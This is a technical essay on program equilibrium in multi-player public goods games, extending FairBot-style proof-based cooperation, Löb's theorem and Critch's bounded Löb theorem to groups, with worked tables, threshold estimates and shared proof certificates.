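Now let member 3 ignore the other two. It consults an oracle about whether PA proves 0 = 1 and contributes if PA doesn't, so its rule is A₃ ↔ ¬□(0 = 1). PA is consistent, so this member always contributes, just as CooperateBot does. Two FairBots that search in PA nevertheless defect against it. They would need a proof that it contributes, and that would again be a proof of PA's consistency. (The CUPOD-like member above is a disguised version of this one. Its row of actions is the same at every world, so PA proves that the two rules are equivalent.)

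This time the FairBots' owners can help by using PA+1, which has the missing fact, PA's consistency, as an axiom. "PA+1 proves X" means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, then X", so on the chain of worlds it is true wherever X holds at every lower world above world 0, whether or not X holds at world 0 itself. The table gives the actions of members 1 and 2 for each combination of theories.

| World | Member 3 | Both search in PA | Both search in PA+1 | Member 1 in PA+1, member 2 in PA |
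|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps | both contribute | both contribute | both contribute |
| 1 | contributes | both keep | both contribute | 1 contributes, 2 keeps |
| 2 and above | contributes | both keep | both contribute | both keep |

If both FairBots use PA+1, all three members contribute. PA+1 proves A₃, so it proves that if E is provable in PA+1, then E is true. PA+1 therefore proves E by Löb's theorem.

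If only member 1 uses PA+1, it can prove that member 3 contributes. But member 2, searching in PA, can't prove this, so it keeps its money. Member 1 then has no proof that member 2 contributes, so it keeps its money too. An owner who upgrades alone therefore gains nothing. In the earlier argument, FairBots with different theories cooperated because their common core could prove every implication that the Löb proof needs. Here the common core is PA, which can't prove the implication for member 3.

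*Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post on the two theorems, treats this sensitivity as a serious practical weakness of cooperation based on Löb's theorem. The choice between two theories can determine whether agents cooperate, even when we are confident that both theories are sound. In the three-member table, two members defect because one of them can't use the consistency of PA in a proof, although that consistency is not in practical doubt.

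No single upgrade is enough for every possible member. The series continues with PA+2, which adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a program called WaitFairBot. It cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) reaches mutual cooperation with it, but one that searches in PA+K or lower doesn't, as the chain of worlds shows. More generally, Barasz and colleagues state that every agent of this proof-searching kind that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. Their paper only sketches the proof because the full version was too long. Moving up the series is still worthwhile, since each sound step adds possible partners without making a FairBot exploitable.

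A stronger theory doesn't help with every program that depends on a failed search. *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes a program that cooperates only if a strong theory proves that its opponent cooperates and a weak theory doesn't. It is meant to exploit opponents that cooperate too obviously, such as CooperateBot. A commenter points out that if the weak theory is PA, this program and a FairBot searching in PA both defect, because the FairBot can't prove that the other program's search in PA failed.

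Giving the FairBot a stronger theory makes no difference. If it cooperated, its proof search would have succeeded, and PA can verify a successful search. The other program would then find a proof in PA that the FairBot cooperates, and would defect. So the two programs never both cooperate, whatever sound theory the FairBot uses.

When searches are bounded, a longer search can partly substitute for a stronger theory. If a search up to some length fails, PA can prove that it fails by checking every string up to that length. *Yet More Modal Combat* suggests a version that replaces the two theories with two searches in the same theory, one short and one very long, so that the long search has room to prove that the short one fails.

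The proof that a search fails can be longer than any proof the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, up to length k, that it will defect. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false, so it defects. If every failed search up to length k had a proof of its failure within length k, this program's defection would also have a proof within that length, and the search would have found it.

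For some matches, we may not know whether the required proof fits within the bound. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is literally CUPOD and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with a FairBot that has the same bound k, because its search fails. The FairBot can cooperate in return only if it proves, within length k, that this search of length k fails. The theory would then also have a proof of about k symbols that no proof of about k symbols leads to a contradiction. Logicians know that such consistency proofs can't be extremely short, but Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether about k symbols are enough. The FairBot might therefore cooperate too, or it might defect against a cooperator.

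### Members that need proof about only some of the others

A group FairBot demands proof that every other member will contribute, but an owner could use an agent that demands proof about only some of them. Say that one member requires another if its rule demands proof that the other will contribute. Each member then contributes exactly when it finds a proof that every member it requires will contribute. Suppose the group also includes one member who always defects.

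Defection then spreads to exactly those members who require the defector, either directly or through a chain of other members.

Defection spreads to all the members because PA is sound. If member j defects, PA doesn't prove that j contributes. Any member i who requires j to contribute therefore can't find the proof it needs and defects too. The same step applies to any member who requires i.

Löb's theorem shows that defection spreads only to members with a chain of requirements leading to the defector. Say that a member is clear if it has no such chain, and let F be the statement that every clear member contributes. A clear member requires only clear members, since otherwise it would have a chain to the defector. F therefore implies that everyone a clear member requires contributes. If F is provable, this consequence is provable too, so the member's rule makes it contribute. This holds for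 every clear member, so PA proves □F → F, and by Löb's theorem it proves F.

In a ring of three, member 1 requires member 2, member 2 requires member 3, and member 3 requires member 1. All three are clear, so all contribute. If a defector replaces member 3, the remaining rules are A₁ ↔ □A₂ and A₂ ↔ □(0 = 1).

| World | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | contributes | contributes | keeps |
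| 1 | contributes | keeps | keeps |
| 2 | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| 3 and above | keeps | keeps | keeps |

Defection moves one member further along the chain with each successive world. A member whose shortest chain to the defector has d steps keeps its money from world d onwards. Proving the outcome also requires a stronger theory with each step. PA+1 proves that member 2 keeps its money, but proving that member 1 does requires PA+2.

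In a ring of twenty, each member needs a proof about only one other program, but a single defector still stops all twenty from contributing because a chain of requirements links every member to every other. Requiring fewer proofs keeps other members contributing only if it also breaks their chains to the defector. If member 1 in the ring of three had no requirements, it would contribute even though members 2 and 3 did not.

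Everyone who has a chain to an illegible contributor defects, even though that program contributes, just as they would if the chain ended at a program written to defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a FairBot whose bound is too small to complete any proof always defects, so it has the same effect on everyone who has a chain to it.

### What the fourth owner gains by defecting

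Because defection spreads, a fourth owner who defects against three group FairBots gets 10, not 25, which is why four group FairBots are a program equilibrium. The owner's payoff also depends on whether the others can analyse the program:

| Fourth owner's program | Fourth owner ends with | Each of the others ends with |
|---|---|---|
| contributes legibly | 20 | 20 |
| keeps its money | 10 | 10 |
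| contributes illegibly | 5 | 15 |

In the last row, an owner whose program the others can't analyse does worse by contributing than by defecting. Critch and colleagues list among the advantages of FairBot-like programs that they reward only legible cooperation, and so don't reward opponents made of unreadable "spaghetti code". This gives owners a reason to write clear code, since contributing legibly earns them 15 units more than contributing illegibly. But an owner who can't make the program clear, perhaps because it is too complicated, is better off making it defect.

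In a group, one member whose cooperation can't be proved makes the others defect, even if they can prove everything they need about one another. In a two-player game, such a program prevents cooperation only between itself and its opponent.

### The price of unanimity

Suppose the fourth player always defects, perhaps because it is a faulty program that nobody can replace. The three group FairBots then don't contribute, and every player gets 10. If the three contributed anyway, they would get 15 each and the defector would get 25, for a total of 70 instead of 40. Their threat to stop contributing has no value here because it can't change the defector's behavior.

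Whether the threat is worth having depends on how likely the fourth player is to be incurable. Suppose the three other owners put that probability at p, and expect the fourth owner to submit whatever program pays best otherwise. If the three submit group FairBots, they get 20 each when the fourth owner responds to incentives and 10 each when it doesn't, which averages 20 − 10p. If they submit programs that always contribute, a fourth owner who responds to incentives will keep the money, so they get 15 each in either case. Group FairBots do better when p is below one half.

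Under a more tolerant rule, such as one where each member contributes if it can prove that at least two of the other three do, the three contributors would still get 15 each. But the rule would be exploitable, and four members using it would not be in equilibrium, because any one of them could defect and get 25.

Owners could also divide the group into clubs, with each member requiring proof only about the rest of its own club. A defector then stops its own club and nobody else. How small can the clubs be before defecting pays? With n players and a pool that doubles, a contribution of 10 gives every player 20/n. A member who keeps the money saves 10 − 20/n and loses 20/n for every other member who stops contributing as a result. If m others stop, defecting brings no gain as long as

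m × 20/n ≥ 10 − 20/n,

which simplifies to m + 1 ≥ n/2. The defector and the members who stop with it must make up at least half of the group. In the four-player game, two clubs of two are just enough. A player who defects loses the partner's contribution and ends with 20, the same as by contributing. With twenty players, the clubs need at least ten members each. In a club of four, a defector would end with 26, because sixteen other players would go on contributing.

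A larger group is more likely to include a member whose code is illegible. If each member is independently legible with probability 0.95, the probability that all members of a group of 20 are legible is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. This probability falls below one half once the group has 14 members. For all 20 to be legible with probability 0.95, each member would have to be legible with probability of about 0.997.

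With clubs of ten, the chance that every member of a given club is legible is somewhat better, at about 0.60. Clubs of four would raise it to 0.81, but with twenty players they are too small to deter a defector.

These figures are probably too pessimistic because they assume independence. Programs that share a library or an author are likely to be legible or illegible together, so whole groups would be legible more often for the same individual rate. In the extreme case, where all 20 members run on the same code and are either all legible or all illegible, the probability that the whole group is legible is 0.95.

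## Groups whose members can only search short proofs, 2016–2019

The group FairBots described so far can't run on a real computer. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, a post on Critch's blog, points out that agents like these are not Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), because no Turing machine can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. If the proof it was searching for didn't exist, a program that went through PA's proofs one by one would never choose an action, and the game would have no outcome.

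A working program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) recalls that some readers of the 2014 results objected to their infinitary methods and worried that not all of them would carry over to finite computations. In 2021 Barasz and colleagues updated their paper to say that bounded versions of its results had yet to be proved. But Critch had already proved a bounded version for FairBot and similar programs in his 2016 preprint, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

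The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover bounded searches. Let p be the statement that every member of the group contributes when each searches proofs of up to k characters. The theorem requires PA to prove that if p has a proof of any length, then p is true, but the members can't find a proof longer than k characters. From their source code, PA can prove only that if p has a proof somewhat shorter than k characters, then p is true. Critch's theorem starts from this weaker premise.

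Pavel Pudlák had already studied bounded statements of consistency. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, from the same blog, his results didn't quite apply because the agents' code often mentions the length of the proofs about them. The statement to be proved therefore contains the number k and changes with it.

### What each step of a proof costs

Critch measures a proof's length in characters rather than lines, because a single line can be too long for any computer to store. His proof system is PA with two features that shorten proofs. Numbers are in binary, so writing the number k takes about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For example, a trillion takes 40 characters. Proofs may also introduce abbreviations, so a long expression that occurs many times only has to be written out once.

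The proof of Löb's theorem combines proofs with one another and reasons about whether they exist. When length matters, each of these steps has a price:

1. Combining two proofs. If "X → Y" has a proof of a characters and X has a proof of b characters, then Y has a proof of a + b characters plus the few needed to write Y.
2. Filling in a number. If "φ(k) for every k" has a proof of N characters, then φ(k) for one particular k has a proof of at most 2N + lg k characters plus a constant. The general proof costs N and the number costs lg k. The other N is enough to write out φ, which can't be longer than the proof that ends with it.
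3. Checking a proof. If X has a proof of ℓ characters, then the statement "X has a proof of ℓ characters" has a proof of at most e(ℓ) characters. The system must also be able to prove this rule about itself.

The function e is the proof expansion function, and its size depends on the details of the proof system. Critch's theorem allows for any such function. Critch and colleagues assume that e(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a bound for their own concrete system. They can show only that e(ℓ) is at most polynomial in ℓ, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of ℓ, but this is still enough.

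### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let p(k) be a statement with a blank for the number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose that the system proves

"for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)."

Critch's theorem says that, if f grows fast enough, there is a threshold T for which the system proves

"for every k greater than T, p(k)."

Critch writes the condition on f as f(k) ≻ e(O(lg k)). In words, take any fixed multiple of lg k, apply e to it, and multiply the result by any constant. From some k onwards, f(k) must be larger. If checking a proof costs a fixed multiple of its length, f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k. The functions k/2, √k and (lg k)² all do this, but 5 lg k doesn't. (When Critch and colleagues restate the theorem in 2022, they ask only that f exceed some positive multiple of lg k. The proof needs the stronger condition,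 which holds in all their applications.)

To prove the theorem, choose a function g that outgrows lg k but is small enough for f(k) to outgrow e(g(k)). The techniques that let a program contain its own text then give a statement ψ(k), also with a blank for k, that is provably equivalent to

"if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)."

This is the sentence Ψ from the ordinary Löb proof with a length limit added. The steps are also much the same, except that one now has to keep track of lengths:

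1. For every k, ψ(k) implies "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". This is half of the equivalence, and one proof of it covers every k.
2. For a particular k, filling in the number gives a proof whose length is a constant plus a multiple of lg k.
3. Now suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Combining it with line 2 proves "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". This takes g(k) characters plus a multiple of lg k.
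4. Checking the supposed proof of ψ(k) takes at most e(g(k)) characters. It shows that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give a proof of p(k). Its length is g(k) + e(g(k)) plus a multiple of lg k.
6. For large k, that length is below f(k), so p(k) is true by the theorem's premise.
7. Lines 3 to 6 have shown, for every large k, that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is what ψ(k) says. The system therefore proves ψ(k) for every large k, and again one proof covers them all.
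8. Filling in a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) whose length is a constant plus a multiple of lg k. Since g outgrows lg k, this is below g(k) once k is large enough.
9. By lines 7 and 8, p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

As k grows, the proof in line 7 gets longer only by what it takes to write a larger number, while the members' limit grows in proportion to k, so the limit eventually exceeds the proof's length.

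Some invented figures show where the threshold comes from. Suppose that e(ℓ) = 10ℓ, that f(k) = k/2, and that the proof of ψ(k) in line 8 takes 20,000 characters. Then g(k) can be k/100. Line 5 takes about 11k/100 characters, well below k/2. Line 8 requires k/100 to be at least 20,000, so the threshold is about two million. Raising k from two million to a trillion lengthens the proof only because k then has 40 binary digits instead of 21.

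The published proof had a gap. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, reports that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol found it while auditing a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. The problem seems to lie in line 6, where the system itself has to prove that f(k) is larger than the total in line 5. It isn't enough for this to be true. Levine's list now includes the problem of establishing this "internal domination" for a specific system. The correction shouldn't matter for groups, because PA can easily prove the comparison when f(k) = k/2 and e is an ordinary polynomial.

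Duclaux and colleagues have also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of the formalisation, but readers don't have to trust the models, because Lean accepts only valid proofs.

### Two agents with different bounds

The theorem implies that two copies of FairBot with the same bound k cooperate for every k above a threshold. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with bound k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem's premise therefore holds with f(k) = k.

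Critch wanted a result for agents with different code and different bounds. For this he introduced a condition called G-fairness, where G is an increasing function. An agent with bound k is G-fair if the system proves

"if there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with this agent, then this agent cooperates,"

where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The condition runs in only one direction, so CooperateBot is G-fair for every G. A FairBot that stops at exactly k characters isn't G-fair, because it might miss a proof slightly longer than k. Its owner would have to let it search further when the opponent's code is longer.

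Critch's second theorem concerns two agents A and B that each come in a version for every bound. Suppose that both are G-fair and that

G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ,

where f satisfies the condition of the bounded Löb theorem. Then there is a number r such that A with bound m and B with bound n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r. It doesn't matter how far apart m and n are.

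The 2^ℓ appears because an agent's code contains its own bound n, and writing n takes about lg n characters. Code of ℓ characters can therefore contain an n of at most about 2^ℓ, so f(2^ℓ) is at least about f(n). The allowance G lets an agent with a small bound handle an opponent whose bound is very large.

The amount of extra searching depends on f. If the work of checking a proof is a fixed multiple of its length, f(k) can be (lg k)². Then f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², and an opponent with 1,000 characters of code requires an allowance of just over six million. With f(k) = √k, the allowance for the same opponent would have about 150 digits.

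### A whole group with one bound

Nobody seems to have published a bounded theorem for three or more proof-searching programs. Critch's cooperation theorem and the bounded results of Critch and colleagues are about two agents, and Duclaux and colleagues restrict their framework to two players. But the bounded Löb theorem applies to any statement p(k), including statements about groups. The extension to n members derived here follows the template that Critch and colleagues used for CIMCIC, their program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

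Suppose n group FairBots each search proofs of up to k characters. Let p(k) be the statement that all n members contribute, and let f(k) be k/2, rounded down.

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters.
2. If all n members contribute, then all members other than member i do. Adding this step to the proof takes some fixed number of characters. Let c be the largest number that any member needs.
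3. There is then a proof of at most k/2 + c characters that all members other than i contribute. If k is at least 2c, this is within the limit, so member i finds the proof and contributes.
4. The same holds for every member, so p(k) is true.

The system can carry out this argument itself. It therefore proves, for every k of at least 2c, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Since k/2 outgrows every multiple of lg k, the bounded Löb theorem gives a threshold above which p(k) is provable. By soundness p(k) is then true, and all n members contribute. (If the system makes the proof write out the number k again in step 2, c also contains a multiple of lg k, which is still less than k/2 for large k.)

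The Lean version of the theorem uses k in place of k/2, but it still applies after a change of variable. Let q(j) be the statement that all n members contribute both when their common bound is 2j and when it is 2j + 1. A proof of q(j) with at most j characters leaves at least j characters for the extra steps, so the existence of such a proof implies q(j), as the theorem requires.

As in the unbounded case, only one direction of each rule matters. A group can include CIMCIC-like members or members that always contribute, as long as it is provable that each of them contributes whenever p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters.

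PrudentBot is a harder case because it also has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that when the limits on proof length are large, PrudentBot and FairBot either both cooperate or both defect. As with CupodTrollBot, which of these happens depends on whether a proof that a search fails fits within the limit. The same is true of two bounded PrudentBots. Critch and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to handle bounded versions of all the agents from the 2014 paper.

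### How the threshold grows with the group

The theorem establishes that a threshold exists but not how large it is. Duclaux and colleagues don't compute one either, because parts of their argument rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without giving its length. Levine lists the two-player threshold as an open problem and says that explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

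Going through the proof again for a group still shows what the threshold depends on. Line 7 uses the premise of the theorem, so it must include a proof of every member's rule from its source code. Let R be the total length of these proofs, including the text of the programs. The constant in line 8 grows roughly in proportion to R, and if e(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ, so does the threshold. In the example with invented figures, 20,000 characters gave a threshold of about two million. Suppose that was for four members. If four more join with equally long code and equally simple rules, the proof needs about 40,000 characters and the threshold rises to about four million.

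With a steeper expansion function, each additional member raises the threshold by more. If e(ℓ) = ℓ³, then g(k) can be at most about the cube root of k/2. A proof of 20,000 characters then requires a threshold of about 16 trillion, and doubling the proof's length multiplies the threshold by eight.

These estimates rest on favourable assumptions, since the proof of a member's rule may be far longer than its code. Levine lists as an open question whether, even for two agents, the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their descriptions.

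The proof system of Duclaux and colleagues sets a firmer lower limit on the proof-length bound, because a proof in it is at least as long as the sentence it proves. In a group of twenty, each member must prove a sentence about the nineteen other programs. If every program has 10,000 characters and nothing shortens their descriptions, that sentence alone has 190,000 characters, so a member limited to shorter proofs can't prove it.

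The proof can be much shorter when all members are copies of the same program. The sentence can quote the code once and state that all n copies contribute, so n adds only about lg n characters. One proof of the program's rule covers every copy. If the programs look for the sentence in this compact form, the threshold for a thousand copies is little higher than for two. For members who share a library but differ in small ways, the threshold would be between those for identical and unrelated programs, since a proof can treat the shared part once.

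When owners write their code independently, this dependence on length can make cooperation fail in a new way. Suppose four owners have agreed on a common bound just above the threshold for their programs. A fifth owner joins with another group FairBot, which uses the same bound but has very long code. If the shortest proof about all five programs no longer fits within the bound, nobody contributes, even though the original four could prove that the newcomer contributes if they could search longer proofs.

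Critch's allowance G protects against many such cases. In a group, each member would search proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the combined length of the other members' code, so the others would search longer proofs if a newcomer's code were long. But no computable function G allows long enough proofs for every program. If one did, a computer could search all proofs up to the length given by G and find out whether any given program eventually contributes. This would solve a version of the halting problem, which no computer can do.

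### Members with different bounds

Let the members have bounds k₁, k₂, …, kₙ, and let member i search proofs of up to kᵢ + G(ℓ) characters. The statement for the bounded Löb theorem is now

p(k) = "whenever all n bounds are greater than k, all n members contribute."

Suppose that p(k) has a proof of f(k) characters. Before a member can use this proof, it has to fill in the n actual bounds. By the price list above, filling in one number turns a proof of N characters into one of at most 2N characters, plus a logarithm and a constant. After one number the length is about 2f(k), after two it is about 4f(k), and after n it is about

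2ⁿ × f(k),

plus logarithmic terms. For two agents this gives 4f(k), the figure in Critch's proof. His requirement that G(ℓ) exceed 6f(2^ℓ) leaves some room for the remaining terms. For twenty members, the factor would be 2²⁰, or about a million. One could pay for this with a larger allowance or by choosing an f about a million times smaller, which would raise the threshold by a similar factor.

The factor comes from overcounting. The length estimate allows N characters for writing the statement again, because a statement can't be longer than its proof. But after the first number has been filled in, the proof is twice as long while the statement is about as long as before. Filling in the second number therefore also adds at most about N characters, for a total of about 3N instead of 4N. By this count, filling in n numbers takes at most about (n + 1)N characters.

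Filling in all the bounds at once is cheaper still, because the statement then needs writing only once. This requires either a rule that allows several numbers to be filled in together or a single number that encodes the whole list of bounds. The total is then at most about

2N + lg k₁ + lg k₂ + … + lg kₙ,

plus a constant that depends on n. The factor is 2 for a group of any size.

Even this is too pessimistic when k is large. For a given group, the length of p(k) is a constant plus the few characters needed to write k, while f(k) grows faster than any multiple of lg k. Writing the statement n more times therefore adds a negligible amount to f(k), so filling in the numbers one by one does no harm. One can again take f(k) = k/2. Every bound kᵢ is greater than k, so half of member i's own bound covers the proof of p(k), and the other half covers the fixed overhead and writing kᵢ. The allowance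 G only has to cover writing the other members' bounds. These bounds are part of the other members' code, so a suitable multiple of ℓ is enough. With such an allowance, all members contribute whenever every bound is above a common threshold.

Without any allowance, the bounds can't be too far apart. If member 1 searches proofs of up to 1,000 characters and member 2's bound is a number with 2,000 binary digits and no shorter description, then any sentence that quotes member 2's code is too long to fit in a proof that member 1 searches. This problem doesn't arise as long as the smallest bound is well above the total length of all the bounds written in binary. For example, bounds of a million and a trillion cause no problem, since a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write.

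### One bound that is too small

Below the threshold, a proof search may fail just because it stops too early. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot when its limit is ten characters, because even the simplest proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. When the limit is a billion characters (around 200,000 pages, by their estimate), it finds the proof and defects.

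A FairBot defects by default, so one with too small a bound stops the rest of its group from cooperating, just as a defector would. If three group FairBots have a bound of a trillion and the fourth has a bound of ten, all four keep their money and end with 10 instead of 20. The first three owners can't fix this by raising their own bounds, because their programs would have to prove that the fourth program cooperates, which is false.

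If longer searches cost money, the owners face a coordination problem. Suppose searching above the threshold costs each owner s units, where s is less than 10, and a very short search costs almost nothing. If the other three owners pay for the long search, the fourth gets 20 − s by paying too and 10 by not paying, so paying is better. But if even one of the others chooses a short search, the long search brings nothing and the fourth owner should save s. "Everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are therefore both equilibria. Economists know this pattern from weakest-link games, in which the lowest contribution determines the result for everyone. The cost of a long search depends on how the programs look for proofs, and trying strings in alphabetical order is very expensive.

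A very short search can help the group if the member using it contributes by default. Suppose that three members are group FairBots with large bounds, and that member 4 keeps its money only if it finds a proof of at most ten characters that at least one other member keeps theirs. The statement to be proved is itself longer than ten characters, so the search must fail, and the system can prove this quickly. The FairBots can therefore treat member 4 as a program that always contributes, and by the bounded Löb theorem all four contribute. When the same kind of member had an unlimited search, the FairBots couldn't prove that it would contribute, so they kept their money.

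This legibility leaves member 4's owner less protected. If a program that always defects replaces one of the other three members, the remaining FairBots keep their money, but member 4's ten-character search doesn't detect the defection, so member 4 contributes alone and ends with 5.

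## Finding the proof in practice: search order and shared certificates, from 2022

A bound above the threshold guarantees that the required proof exists, but the group's members still have to find it. The programs that Critch and colleagues describe try every string in alphabetical order, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. An alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10³⁴ strings of 20 characters. A computer checking a billion billion of them per second would need about 300 million years, and each extra character would multiply that time by 50. A proof about a group of programs would probably be many thousands of characters long.

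Checking a proof takes little computation compared with finding one. Each of the n members runs its own search, even though one proof would do for all of them.

### Trying the right proof first

Critch and colleagues agree that alphabetical search is "terribly inefficient" and note that Caspar Oesterheld raised this objection in 2019. They reply that the proof of the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order in which programs try strings. If two FairBots both first try the proof of their mutual cooperation, they stop within a fraction of a second and cooperate.

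They offer this as a trivial example, but it takes some care to make it work. The owner can put the proof in a separate file rather than in the program itself. The proof quotes the program's source code, so a proof inside the program would have to contain a complete copy of itself. The program tries the file's contents first and, if they aren't a valid proof, tries every other string. It takes the same action whatever the file contains, so a proof about the program doesn't need to quote the file.

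A better search order doesn't help when there is no proof to find. If one member is a defector, each group FairBot has to rule out every string up to its bound before it keeps its money, so in practice it never acts. A real program would need a time limit, but if it gives up after an hour, it may miss a proof within its bound, and the bounded theorem relies on the program finding that proof. Critch and colleagues expect real agents to use heuristics like those in the proof assistants HOL and Coq, and they accept that the details of the proofs will have to vary with each implementation.

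### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues also describe what such a proof might look like for two human institutions, A and B. Each institution first adopts policies, and a culture, that make it cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives of each then inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel. The institutions attach the inspection records to a signed document, the "cooperative affidavit", which argues as follows:

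1. The document and the records are a self-fulfilling prediction that A and B will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read and understand them, and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. A's policies make it cooperate when it concludes that B will, and B's policies do the same with respect to A.
4. By points 2 and 3, both institutions will cooperate.

The argument is circular, since readers in point 2 rely on a prediction that nothing supports until point 4. Critch and colleagues answer that the bounded Löb theorem shows some such circular arguments are valid. Most of the work is in adopting the policies in point 3 and producing records that establish them. The document's prediction would be unfounded without those policies.

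The affidavit is a statement of fact that obliges nobody to do anything. A contract would change the payoffs. In the four-player public goods game, a player gains 5 by keeping the money, so a contract with a penalty above 5 would make contributing the better choice whatever the others did. The affidavit has no penalty. Its prediction may be false if A's policies differ from the records, and signing the affidavit doesn't make the prediction true. Unlike a program whose text is fixed, an institution can also change its policies after the inspection, so the affidavit is reliable only while those policies remain in force.

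Others have preferred binding commitments. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, proposes a wrapper that holds AI agents to what they attest, for agents that can't read one another's code. Contracts also have some experimental support. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports tests of six language models, scored on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (the cooperative outcome). The models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism and 0.80 when they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The tests didn't include proof-based programs.

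### One certificate for the whole group

Critch and colleagues write the affidavit for two institutions. The extension to n programs derived here replaces it with a formal proof, a certificate that someone writes once and sends to every member. It has three parts:

- n inspection records, where record i is a proof from member i's source code that member i contributes if E has a short enough proof
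- a step that combines the records into "if E has a short enough proof, then E"
- the argument of the bounded Löb theorem, which turns this into a proof of E.

Each member checks the certificate, adds the short step from E to "all the others contribute", and contributes. This replaces n exponential searches with one certificate and n checks.

With the invented figures used earlier for the bounded theorem, the proof of ψ(k) takes 20,000 characters, and proving inside the system that a proof is valid takes ten times the length of that proof. The certificate needs both, so it is about 220,000 characters long, or 44 pages of 5,000 characters each.

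Every member checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust its writer, which could be one of the owners or a language model. By contrast, the members would have to trust a shared process that decided for the group. For human institutions, sharing records also reduces the number of inspections. If each of twenty institutions inspected all the others, there would be 380 inspections, but if everyone accepts the same records, twenty are enough.

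If one record is missing, the combining step fails and nobody has a proof of E, even if the other n − 1 records are valid. All n members then fall back on a full search, which they can't finish in practice.

A wrong record has the same effect on programs, because they find the mistake when they check the proof, but human inspectors may overlook it. Suppose four institutions play the public goods game and the records wrongly describe the fourth as FairBot-like. The other three believe the records and contribute. If the fourth keeps its money, it ends with 25 and the others end with 15 each. A sound proof system protects a group FairBot from this, but an institution depends on the inspection being accurate.

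A certificate can also become outdated even when the programs would still cooperate. If one owner changes a comment, the program's rule stays the same, but the certificate quotes the old text, so someone has to redo it. A tool could probably redo it automatically, which would be much easier than getting all the owners to agree on identical code, as CliqueBot requires.

### What people have built

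In Open Problem 4, Critch and colleagues ask whether two FairBots can be implemented with heuristic proof search in HOL or Coq so that they run on an ordinary retail computer and halt with mutual cooperation. They conjecture that the answer is yes. They also ask how much the two implementations can differ before this stops working, which matters even more for a group whose members have many different owners.

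As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a run, for two agents or more. The existing results are machine-checked theorems about pairs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean library of nine programs, with manually written proofs of what they do against one another. Duclaux and colleagues cover twelve programs, or 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. They settle 69 of these pairs, and the other nine depend on the open question of how long a proof of a failed search has to be.

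No machine has carried out the agents' own proof searches, although Levine describes this kind of cooperation as machine-checked. Duclaux and colleagues call completing such a search "computationally impractical" and, instead of running the programs, prove what they would do. Their Lean proofs can't serve as certificates, because the programs look for proofs in a version of Peano Arithmetic, and the Lean theorem shows only that a suitable proof exists there, without writing it out. Programs that accepted Lean proofs instead would need a new theorem about their behavior.

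The formalisation has still been useful, because informal reasoning about these programs is easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues had stated that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID in fact defects against every program if its bound is large enough. The statement "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects, because the "if" part is then false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore gives it the proof it is looking for, and by Löb's theorem it defects. The same argument applies to a group version that keeps its money if it can prove that its own contribution would imply that someone else keeps theirs. This version also keeps its money in every group, so one such member would stop every group FairBot from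 contributing.

Open Problem 7 is to develop a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, attaching a number of characters to every □. Critch and colleagues want to build this logic into the existing program that computes what unbounded agents do, so that it also reports how long a proof each search needs (their Open Problem 8). The owners of a group could then enter their n rules and read off the bounds they need.

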